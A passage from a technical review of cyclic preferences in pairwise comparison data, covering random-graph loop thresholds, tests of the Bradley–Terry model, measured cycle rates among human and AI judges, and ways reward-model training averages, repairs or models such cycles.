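| 500 | 1 | Nearly all | Loops start to become common |
| 3,450 | 7 | 95% | The graph becomes connected |
| 15,800 | 32 | 37% | p reaches 1/√n |
| 50,800 | 102 | One or two pairs | The last unfilled loops disappear |

The preprint by Jiang and colleagues gives the range as 1/n² to 1/n, an error that Hirani and colleagues corrected. Kahle's theorem gives 1/n to 1/√n. Xu and colleagues, who share an author with the preprint, use the same limits as Kahle, as does *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026). For 1,000 items, the preprint's range ends at 500 pairs, where the correct range begins. Anyone relying on the preprint's range would conclude that a connected random graph almost never has a harmonic part, when a barely connected one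 almost always does. The error doesn't affect the preprint's own application, because its graph of Netflix films lacks fewer than 0.22% of the possible edges and is far too dense for unfilled loops under either range.

The usual theoretical setting falls inside Kahle's range. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), researchers studying many items typically assume a sparse but connected graph, most often a random one of this kind. Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015) report in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* that ranking n items takes on the order of n·log n random comparisons, while removing the harmonic part takes on the order of n^(3/2). Kahle's sharper threshold adds a factor of √(log n) to the second figure.

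Small sets of items need a larger share of the pairs than the formula predicts. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 100 random graphs per setting, unfilled loops disappeared once about 70% of all pairs were compared for 16 items, 50% for 32 and 40% for 64. The formula gives 51%, 40% and 31%. Giving every item the same number of partners helped a little. For 16 items, 72 pairs were then enough, compared with 84 when each pair was chosen independently.

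A loop can also stay open long after it appears. Ababneh and Kahle prove that, as random pairs accumulate, some loops stay open while the number of compared pairs grows by a factor of roughly √n, or about 32 for 1,000 items.

### Testing whether any scores fit

Seshadri and Ugander derived lower limits on the number of labels any test needs to detect a contradiction when nobody knows where it is. They studied the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding an option does not change the relative chances of choosing the others. When every choice is between two items, this assumption is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. They measured a departure by δ, the total variation distance between the true choice probabilities and the closest ones that satisfy the model.

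If the comparisons cover all pairs of n items, any test that is reliable in the worst case needs a total number of labels of at least the order of n/δ². For choices from every possible subset of the items, the number grows exponentially with n. But if the pairs form a single ring, their limit does not grow with n at all. (As printed, it even falls as n grows, which they attribute to a loose step in the proof.)

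The earlier calculation for three items shows why testing a ring takes so few labels. If each of ten items in a ring beats the next 60% of the time, the log-odds around the ring add up to ten times ln 1.5. About 20 labels per pair then give an 80% chance of detection, for a total of about 200, the same as for three items. In a complete graph, the same amount of contradiction could be spread over the loops in very many ways, and a general test has to distinguish all of them from noise.

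Seshadri and Ugander therefore suggest using a small budget of comparisons on one large cycle. This is a reasonable way to look for contradictions, but finding none provides no evidence about pairs outside the cycle, and contradictions within it can cancel out. A cycle is also one of the worst designs for estimating scores.

Their paper offers no test of its own and warns against several older ones. In simulations by other researchers, standard economics tests often rejected data that satisfied the assumption, even in very large samples, and often accepted data that violated it. Another approach estimates every choice probability freely and compares that fit with the model's. It is valid with enough data, but testing all pairs takes on the order of n² labels, compared with the lower limit of n.

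Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, closed this gap for complete graphs. They measure the size of a departure from the Bradley–Terry model as roughly the root-mean-square difference between the true win probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With n items and k labels on every pair, their test detects departures down to a size of order 1/√(nk), and they prove that no test can do better by more than a constant factor. With four times as many items, detecting a departure of the same size takes a quarter as many labels per pair but four times as many in total. They also show that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking disagree with the Borda count. With only a few labels per pair, the smallest departures that could change the ranking are therefore about as large as the smallest detectable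 ones.

Their guarantees require a connected graph in which items are compared with similar numbers of others and no group is poorly linked to the rest. Complete graphs and random graphs that are dense enough qualify, but a collection of isolated pairs does not.

The test also ignores every pair with fewer than two labels, because single labels can't reveal some contradictions. Suppose all items are equally good, so each comparison is 50/50. Then suppose people have a 60/40 preference on every pair, in a direction chosen at random for each. With one label per pair, the two cases produce exactly the same distribution of results, so even a complete graph with many loops can't distinguish them. Repeated labels can, because they agree with each other more often in the second case.

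*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that Kendall and Babington Smith's older test, which counts circular triangles, has little power even with a fixed number of items and is fundamentally unsuited to large sparse graphs. The paper proposes tests for such graphs and outlines versions for the Bradley–Terry model. In some settings, its approach is about as powerful as a benchmark that uses advance knowledge of which cycles to look for.

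A test can reject the Bradley–Terry model because the logistic curve is wrong, even when the scores are sound, so rejection does not establish that preferences are cyclic. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend their approach to models that use other curves to turn score gaps into win probabilities. The detection limit for complete graphs is again on the order of 1/√(nk), and for other graphs their bounds depend on how the compared pairs are connected. Each test assumes one chosen curve, so a rejection would suggest a problem with the preferences themselves only if it held across several curves.

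## How cyclic are real human and AI preferences?

A loop of comparisons can reveal a cycle but not its cause. Cycles have four main causes, each of which leaves a different trace in the data.

| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Labelling noise | The cycle fades as judges compare each pair more often |
| One judge weighing several criteria | The cycle remains when the same judge repeats the comparisons |
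| Consistent people who disagree | The cycle appears in the pooled labels but in no single person's |
| Order or wording effects | The cycle changes when the responses swap places or the question's wording changes |

Order effects matter most for AI judges. A judge that always picks the first response it reads will produce a cycle if it sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. Swapping the responses in each pair reverses the cycle, and averaging the results from both orders gives three ties.

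### Cycles among consistent people

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three groups of equal size each have a clear ranking of three responses.

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, by two thirds | B, by two thirds | C, by two thirds |

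Everyone here is consistent, and nobody has made a mistake. More labels would only make the cycle clearer.

Even if each person ranks three responses consistently, disagreement between people can produce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But those majorities can't all exceed two thirds, because each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three shares add up to at most 2. If all three shares exceed two thirds in a large sample, at least some of the individual judgements must be cyclic. For a cycle of four responses, the limit is three quarters.

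Three responses can be ranked in six ways. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) estimates by simulation that only about 6% of the ways to divide a population among these rankings produce a majority cycle.

### Do more responses make cycles inevitable?

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three labellers each draw a ranking of n responses at random, the probability that their majority preferences contain at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also under the Luce model if the responses' weights stay within fixed bounds. In that model, a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then makes each later choice from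 the remaining responses in the same way. The researchers conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

When all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Three labellers can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or one in 18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance of avoiding a cycle is at most (17/18)^(n/3). This bound is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300.

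But the expected share of triples that are cyclic stays at one in 18 regardless of the number of responses. The theorem is about whether there is any cycle at all, and a language model can give so many different responses to a prompt that there would be a cycle among them even if cycles were very rare.

The Luce model also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Under this model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so a reward model could represent the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles arise from sampling noise, because the majority in a small panel of labellers sometimes differs from the majority in the population.

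These errors occur mainly between responses that are almost equally good. With 101 labellers, the majority favours the worse response less than once in 100,000 times when the score gap is 1, but about 16% of the time when the gap is 0.2. As the number of responses grows within a fixed range of scores, more of them have similar scores, so cycles become more likely. The paper also finds that it becomes rare for one response to win a majority against every other, again because the highest-scoring responses have similar scores.

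If all rankings are equally likely, larger panels do not remove the cycles, because the population is evenly split on every pair. But the majorities in those cycles become very narrow as the panel grows.

Real preferences are far from independent random rankings. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and disagreements often follow a pattern. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when an odd number of voters rank options by how close they are to each voter's ideal on a single scale, such as length. With two or more scales, cycles can occur. Correlated preferences can also create cycles, as Condorcet's three groups show.

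People can disagree sharply about moral dilemmas without their majority preferences forming a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used a statistical model to divide human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, among three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common ranking protected children and pregnant women, while the second protected doctors and executives. If people followed these rankings exactly, the 59% group would win every vote, so there could be no majority cycle.

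Majority cycles do occur in large populations. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in 2001, in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. But we can't tell from the theorem how common they are, because that depends on how people's preferences are correlated.

### Can one person have cyclic preferences?

The classic evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In one experiment, Tversky offered students pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1 in 24 and 25 cents, and each chance of winning was shown as a sector of a disc. Most participants usually chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, since the chances looked nearly the same, but the better chance of winning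 when the gambles were far apart. A series of small steps towards larger prizes therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the one they started with.

A person comparing AI responses might similarly ignore small losses of accuracy in favour of better style until the accumulated loss became obvious.

Tversky's experiment was designed to find cycles, not to measure how common they are. He selected eight of 18 students because they had shown some tendency towards intransitive choices in an earlier session, and each then judged every pair 20 times. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed the data with a more suitable test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight.

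In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made the more fundamental objection that someone who makes the same choice 20 times over several weeks may change their mind between sessions. Their answers then resemble the votes of 20 people, and a majority cycle can appear even if the person's preferences were transitive on every occasion. The right test is whether the three shares in a cycle add up to more than 2, the limit derived above. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with transitive preferences.

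This doesn't prove that the participants were always consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time each, the shares add up to 1.8, so the data pass the test whatever caused the cycle. A reward model can't reproduce such a cycle, whether or not the participants were consistent.

The human preference datasets described earlier consist mostly of isolated pairs, stars or complete rankings, so they can't show how cyclic people's judgements of AI responses are. AI judges are much cheaper to test. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B as a judge of responses from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and found that 10.8% of the model's judgements were intransitive overall.

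### Cycle rates for AI judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Each test used one triple of responses per instruction, with one response from each of three language models. The researchers showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each response.

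With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of triples were intransitive when the three models clearly differed in quality, and 8.45% were when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four tests, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. In more than 96% of its triples, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one preference.

Position bias explains only some of the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Averaging its judgments over both presentation orders produced 17% to 44% fewer intransitive triples than showing each pair in one random order. Some cycles remained even when all three preferences were the same in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the model applies different criteria to different pairs when responses are similar in quality.

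Those cycles largely disappeared when preferences were averaged over instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 models contained no cycle, although no single set of scores matched their strengths exactly. For example, it rated its own responses level with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. If the scores were consistent, it would also have preferred its own responses to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. With 805 instructions, this difference could be due to chance.

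Ties can make judges look far more cyclic than they are. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. Scores can represent the second pattern. For example, a judge that can't detect gaps smaller than 1 would produce it for responses with scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of violations.

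Their own experiment separates the two. They had six small language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 4B, compare 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. Each model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, a model tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. In 0% to 4.9%, it preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C. No model produced a full cycle on either set.

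The published percentages are consistent with totals of 243 triples for the school texts and 225 for the essays, so a judge with no observed cycles could still have a true cycle rate of up to about 1%. The method also removes many potential cycles by turning doubtful preferences into ties, which is reasonable if the aim is to find cycles that are not caused by position.

Other studies count cycles differently:

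- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare every pair among four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2. They report the share of prompts with any cycle and leave out tied pairs. Without ties, coin flips would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. It treats some triples as untestable because one answer's two wins already rule out a cycle, so its rates should be higher than shares of all triples.
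- *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, an AI judge used on political science data, on every pair among 80 responses.

| Source | Judge | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| *Voting with the Graph* | GPT-5.2 | 5.0% of prompts |
| *Voting with the Graph* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% of prompts |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% of testable triples |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% of testable triples |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% of testable triples |
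| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% of triples |

The figures in the first two rows would be lower as shares of triples. Without ties, if four responses contain a cycle, one or two of their four triples are cyclic, so 5.0% of prompts corresponds to 1.3–2.5% of triples.

The cycle rate also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the share of prompts with a cycle ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four sets of instructions. The instructions that produced the fewest cycles also gave the lowest accuracy, 76.8% compared with 85.7% for those that produced the most. *Voting with the Graph* attributes this to cautious instructions, which lead to more ties and so to fewer preferences that could form a cycle. A low cycle rate may therefore mean only that the judge often called a tie.

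### How much survives controls for noise?

AI judges are least stable on close comparisons. When JEV gave its choice a probability between 50% and 70%, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner 11% of the time. When the probability was above 95%, the swap changed the winner in none of 12,103 pairs. So cycles that depend on near-ties are weak evidence of a real conflict, and they do little harm if the responses are almost equally good.

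*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cycles in language models' preferences are not ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were asked to prioritise homelessness cases and emergency patients. Each dataset had between 325 and 698 cases, and the models compared 40% of the pairs. If items have evenly spaced scores, Bradley–Terry noise makes the share of cyclic triples fall as 1/n² as the number of items, n, grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart in score. For these models, the share stayed roughly constant as n grew.

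But this test can't distinguish the two explanations, because the researchers varied the number of items by taking random subsets of the same cases. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever caused the cycles, so Bradley–Terry noise would also have given a constant share.

Chawla and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. The researchers then tested the choices for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Choices satisfy this condition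 if they come from a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise on each item's score.

Almost every combination of model and task violated the condition by more than such noise would explain. The violations remained when the researchers fixed the order and the wording. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

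However, most violations of this condition need not be cycles. In a separate sample of 11,841 triples, JEV's preferences violated the strong condition in 19.8% of triples but were inconsistent in direction in only 1.6%, so conflicts in strength were about twelve times as common as conflicts in direction.

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which an AI judge draws on several rankings, each with its own weight. The model usually predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. A single AI judge can thus behave like Condorcet's three groups, with different answers based on different rankings. The researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns.

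In moral dilemmas, some of the rankings seem to reflect recognisable values, such as protecting the vulnerable, while in factual tasks they often seem to reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings but 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples in that task. Better knowledge should remove such conflicts, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about values.

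For judgements of general quality, cycles that aren't caused by noise are probably rare. With competent judges and controls for order, the measured rates range from less than 1% to about 8% of triples. The highest rates come from comparisons of similar responses, where noise is most likely. Measuring the rate of cycles without noise precisely would require repeating each comparison many times and counting only cycles in which all three majorities are statistically clear. The evidence for conflicts beyond noise is strongest for moral dilemmas and difficult factual questions, but it mainly shows that a single ranking with noise can't explain the judgements, rather than that cycles are common.

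## Should cyclic preferences be averaged, repaired or modelled?

Developers can deal with cyclic labels in three ways. They can train an ordinary reward model, which averages the conflicting labels into a single set of scores. They can repair the data by deleting judgements until no cycle is left. Or they can drop the single score and use a model that can represent a cycle. Averaging is the default because it happens whenever someone fits a Bradley–Terry model without checking for cycles.

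### What averaging produces

For a compared pair, let p be the share of labels that favour the first response and q the share that the reward model predicts. The average training loss per label is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This splits into a part that depends only on p, which no choice of scores can change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two shares:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

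The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Summing over all pairs gives Pukdee and colleagues' theorem that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores with the smallest average divergence from the data, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. If some set of scores fits every pair, training on unlimited data will recover it. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, which depends partly on how the developer divided the labels among the pairs.

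Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, and the developer has 100 labels on A–B, 100 on B–C and only 10 on C–A. The best fit makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. For B, this means that the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Call it d. A won 60 of its comparisons with B and 4 of its comparisons with C, so

100·P(A beats B) + 10·P(A beats C) = 64,

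where the gap is d for the first probability and 2d for the second. The solution is d = 0.30. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, whereas the data say 40%.

This fit has a total divergence of about 1.5, compared with 4.2 if all three responses tie. Nearly all of the 1.5 comes from the ten labels on C–A, because it is cheaper to be badly wrong about ten labels than slightly wrong about two hundred. Changing only the number of labels on that pair changes the ranking:

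| Labels on C–A | Fitted order | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C | 65% |
| 100 | Three-way tie | 50% |
| 1,000 | C, B, A | 41% |

The earlier example, which leaves out a pair altogether, is the extreme case. Policy training then magnifies the result. At a penalty strength τ of 0.1, the first row's reward gap of 0.61 between A and C multiplies the policy's odds of producing A rather than C by about 430, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

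Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target with both sets of preferences. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. More labels reduced the sampling error but could not remove the error caused by using scores to represent the altered preferences.

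Giving every pair the same total weight would prevent the label counts from determining the order, and the three responses in the example would tie. But each label on C–A would then count ten times as much as each label on the other pairs, so chance variation in those ten labels would strongly affect the scores.

Equal weights also don't guarantee the same scores as Hodge decomposition. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain that a balanced design can recover the score part of numerical margins, but that this doesn't hold in general for win–loss data. This is because the Bradley–Terry fit minimises error in the win probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the score gaps.

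Some ways of collecting data rule out cycles. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two fixed sources. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the winning source and its probability under the losing one. A developer gets data of this kind by pairing outputs from a strong model with outputs from a weak one and always marking the strong model's output as better. The reward then measures which model a response resembles, which may differ from what people prefer. Independence fails when someone makes the winning response by editing the losing one, and the researchers warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit such data.

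### Does a majority winner still come first?

Averaging can also fail to rank a response first when it beats every other by majority vote. In the earlier example with five judges, three ranked A first and two ranked B first. A wins both of its majority votes, but B has more individual wins. When every pair has the same number of labels, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by total wins, so B comes first.

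Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well in practice despite this defect because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and allow the labels to form cycles. They prove that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. If the labels follow a single ranking, the rewards follow it too.

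The reason is again that scores follow total wins. If response i scores at least as high as response j, the model predicts that i will do at least as well as j against every third response and win at least half the time against j. The predicted total for i is therefore at least as high as for j, and at the best fit, predicted totals equal actual totals. Among n responses, one that beat all the others has n − 1 wins, and the others have at most n − 2 because each lost to it.

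This result concerns only the order of the rewards, because by Ford's theorem a response that never lost has no finite best-fitting score. Any finite gap between that response and its rivals comes from a penalty or from stopping the fit early. The squared penalty used earlier keeps the same order.

The winner is also defined by the collected labels, which may not match what most people prefer. Suppose there are nine responses and, for each of the other eight, 60% of people prefer A. With one independent label per pair, A has only a 1.7% chance of winning all eight of its comparisons. If it loses any of them, the theorem doesn't guarantee that A comes first, even though a majority prefers it to each rival.

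The assumption that every pair has a label is the hardest to meet. Xiao and colleagues point to InstructGPT's rankings, which cover every pair but can't contain a cycle, so the theorem adds little in that case. When the comparisons form isolated pairs or stars, some pairs have no label, and it's often impossible to tell from the labels whether any response would win a majority against each of the others.

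For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the results. In the example with five judges, this puts A first. Each pair contributes only one result, so heavily labelled pairs don't dominate. But a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Majorities based on few labels are also unreliable. With ten labels, the less popular side of a 60/40 preference wins about 17% of the time.

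### Repairing the preference graph

Repair methods treat cycles as mistakes and remove the judgements that seem to cause them. Two recent methods do this for AI judges by approximating the minimum feedback arc set, which is the set of judgements with the lowest total weight whose removal eliminates every cycle.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents preference graph ensemble and denoising (PGED), a method with three steps.

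1. Several AI judges compare every pair of responses. For each pair, PGED adds up the votes in each direction and uses the totals as arrow weights.
2. A greedy procedure puts the responses in order. It moves any response with no remaining losses to the front and any with no remaining wins to the back. If there are none, it takes the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses and puts it next from the front. PGED then deletes every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one.
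3. PGED ranks each response by how many others one can reach from it along the remaining arrows.

Suppose three judges prefer A to B by two votes to one, B to C by three to none, and C to A by two to one. PGED ranks B first because it has the largest surplus, with four wins and two losses. C then beats A, so the order is B, C, A, and PGED deletes the three votes that disagree with it. But the order A, B, C also disagrees with three votes, so a repair that deletes just as many votes would put A first instead of last. Averaging would put A in the middle, because B has four wins, A three and C two.

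To test PGED, Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B, an open language model, generate ten responses per question and used three small judges to pick the best. They report average results over five benchmarks covering code, mathematics and general assistance.

| How the response was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B as judge | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as judge, Bradley–Terry scores | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-72B as judge, arrows deleted | 55.0 |
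| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.7 |
| Three small judges, combined graph, no deletion | 54.9 |
| Three small judges, full PGED | 57.0 |

Deletion helped every judge tested, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. Individual results are less certain. For example, on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, deletion raised the three judges' score by 2.6 points, or about four problems.

They also used PGED to choose training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. PGED beat random selection, but always picking the longest response scored only 1.6 to 3.5 points lower than PGED on four tests.

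Their theorem gives little support for using three judges. It assumes that a true ranking exists and that each judge independently reverses each preference with a probability below one half. The chance of failing to recover the ranking then falls exponentially with the number of judges. For ten fully ranked responses and a 20% error rate, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only with at least 167 judges, and it guarantees nothing with three. Its independence assumption is also unlikely to hold for language models trained on similar text.

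### Repair during training

The other method runs during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues, in *Voting with the Graph*, call it Topological Consensus Rewards (originally Deconflicted Graph Rewards). At each training step, the policy generates a small group of responses to a prompt and an AI judge compares every pair. The method orders the responses with the same greedy procedure and deletes the comparisons that contradict that order. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled within the group.

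They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with five runs per method, and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Source of the reward | Win rate (standard deviation over runs) |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 49.1 (0.5) |
| Reversing arrows instead of deleting them | 51.0 (1.0) |
| Plackett–Luce, an extension of Bradley–Terry | 51.5 (1.5) |
| Plain win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 (1.0) |
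| Deleting arrows at random to break cycles | 51.6 (0.9) |
| Least-squares scores from Hodge decomposition | 52.5 (1.0) |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 (1.1) |

With five runs per model, the standard error of the difference between two of the trained models is about 0.7 points. The repair method leads least-squares scores by 0.4 points, which is less than one standard error, and plain win rates by 1.3 points, which is about two. Least squares is a form of averaging, so this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer repair.

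A large gain would be surprising, because the method rarely changes anything when groups of responses are small. Without a cycle, no comparison contradicts the ranking, and the rewards are essentially win rates. In a test with four responses per prompt, 6.7% of prompts had a cycle under the judge instructions used for training. Larger groups would contain cycles more often.

Liu and colleagues argue that mistaken arrows tend to be in more cycles than correct ones. In their simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the deleted arrows were mistakes, compared with 20% of all arrows. The argument fails for the smallest cycles. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its three verdicts form a cycle, each arrow has the same 40% chance of being wrong, so the choice of which to delete is arbitrary.

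### What repair takes away

In a perfectly balanced cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three responses have equal surpluses. The greedy procedure has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the response listed first. If that is A, the procedure deletes C's win over A and assigns rewards of 1 to A, 0 to B and −1 to C. Plain win rates would have given all three the same reward. Training on the repaired rewards would therefore favour A, even though the comparisons give no overall reason to prefer it.

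With noisy AI judges, such errors may average out over many prompts. But with Condorcet's three groups, two thirds of people prefer C to A, so the deleted arrow represents a real majority. Training on the repaired data would teach the policy that A is the best response and C the worst, with no record of that majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

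Repair also removes the information that determines the size of the gaps between rewards. A win graph without cycles is never strongly connected, so by Ford's theorem the repaired data have no finite Bradley–Terry estimate. They determine at most an order of the items. The size of each reward then comes from a counting rule, such as wins minus losses, or from a penalty.

Deletion can do further damage when data are sparse. Removing the smallest possible set of arrows never disconnects a comparison graph, because each deleted arrow was part of a loop whose other arrows remain. But it can turn a ring into a path, which nearly doubled the worst standard error in the earlier example with ten items. Greedy deletion can disconnect the graph. Suppose two groups each contain a cycle, and the only link between them is a win by P over U. If U has the largest surplus of wins because of its results within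 its own group, the procedure ranks U first and deletes P's win, although that arrow was in no cycle. The graph splits in two, and the order of the two groups becomes arbitrary. PGED and Topological Consensus Rewards mostly avoid this problem by having AI judges compare every pair, which is too expensive for most human data.

### Giving each response a vector

The third option is to keep the cycle and model it, for example by training a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a network can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs, but comparing K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 readings, instead of the K needed to score each response separately. Its prediction can also change when the two responses swap places.

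Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It reads each response once and gives it a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds that i beats j are

a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

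The formula also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the sine of the angle from i to j. Response i therefore beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle of equally strong preferences. If each length is about 0.68, the log-odds for each pair are about 0.41, which reproduces the 60% cycle.

With longer vectors, the model sums several such terms, one for each pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates are enough to represent any table of log-odds for k responses. Another component adjusts each term's weight based on the prompt.

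They tested the model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got between 50% and 63%. Any set of scores must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so a model that assigns scores can get at most 67% right.

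Results on ordinary preferences are harder to interpret. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, the best version of the General Preference Model scored 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. A benchmark of separate pairs contains no cycles, so the improvement probably comes from something other than modelling cycles, such as how the extra components change training.

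Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons. They also gave longer responses, in one case 65% longer. When the benchmark corrected for length, they did worse than the Bradley–Terry policies in 10 of the 12. AI judges often favour long answers, so the corrected figures are probably the better guide.

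### Separating scores from cycles

The General Preference Model cannot always represent a response that is better than everything in a cycle. With two coordinates, a response beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction. Three responses in a cycle can't all fit within half a turn, so no vector can beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that more coordinates help, but that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle in which no vector can beat every response.

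Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score r to the formula:

log-odds that i beats j = (r_i − r_j) + v_iᵀWv_j,

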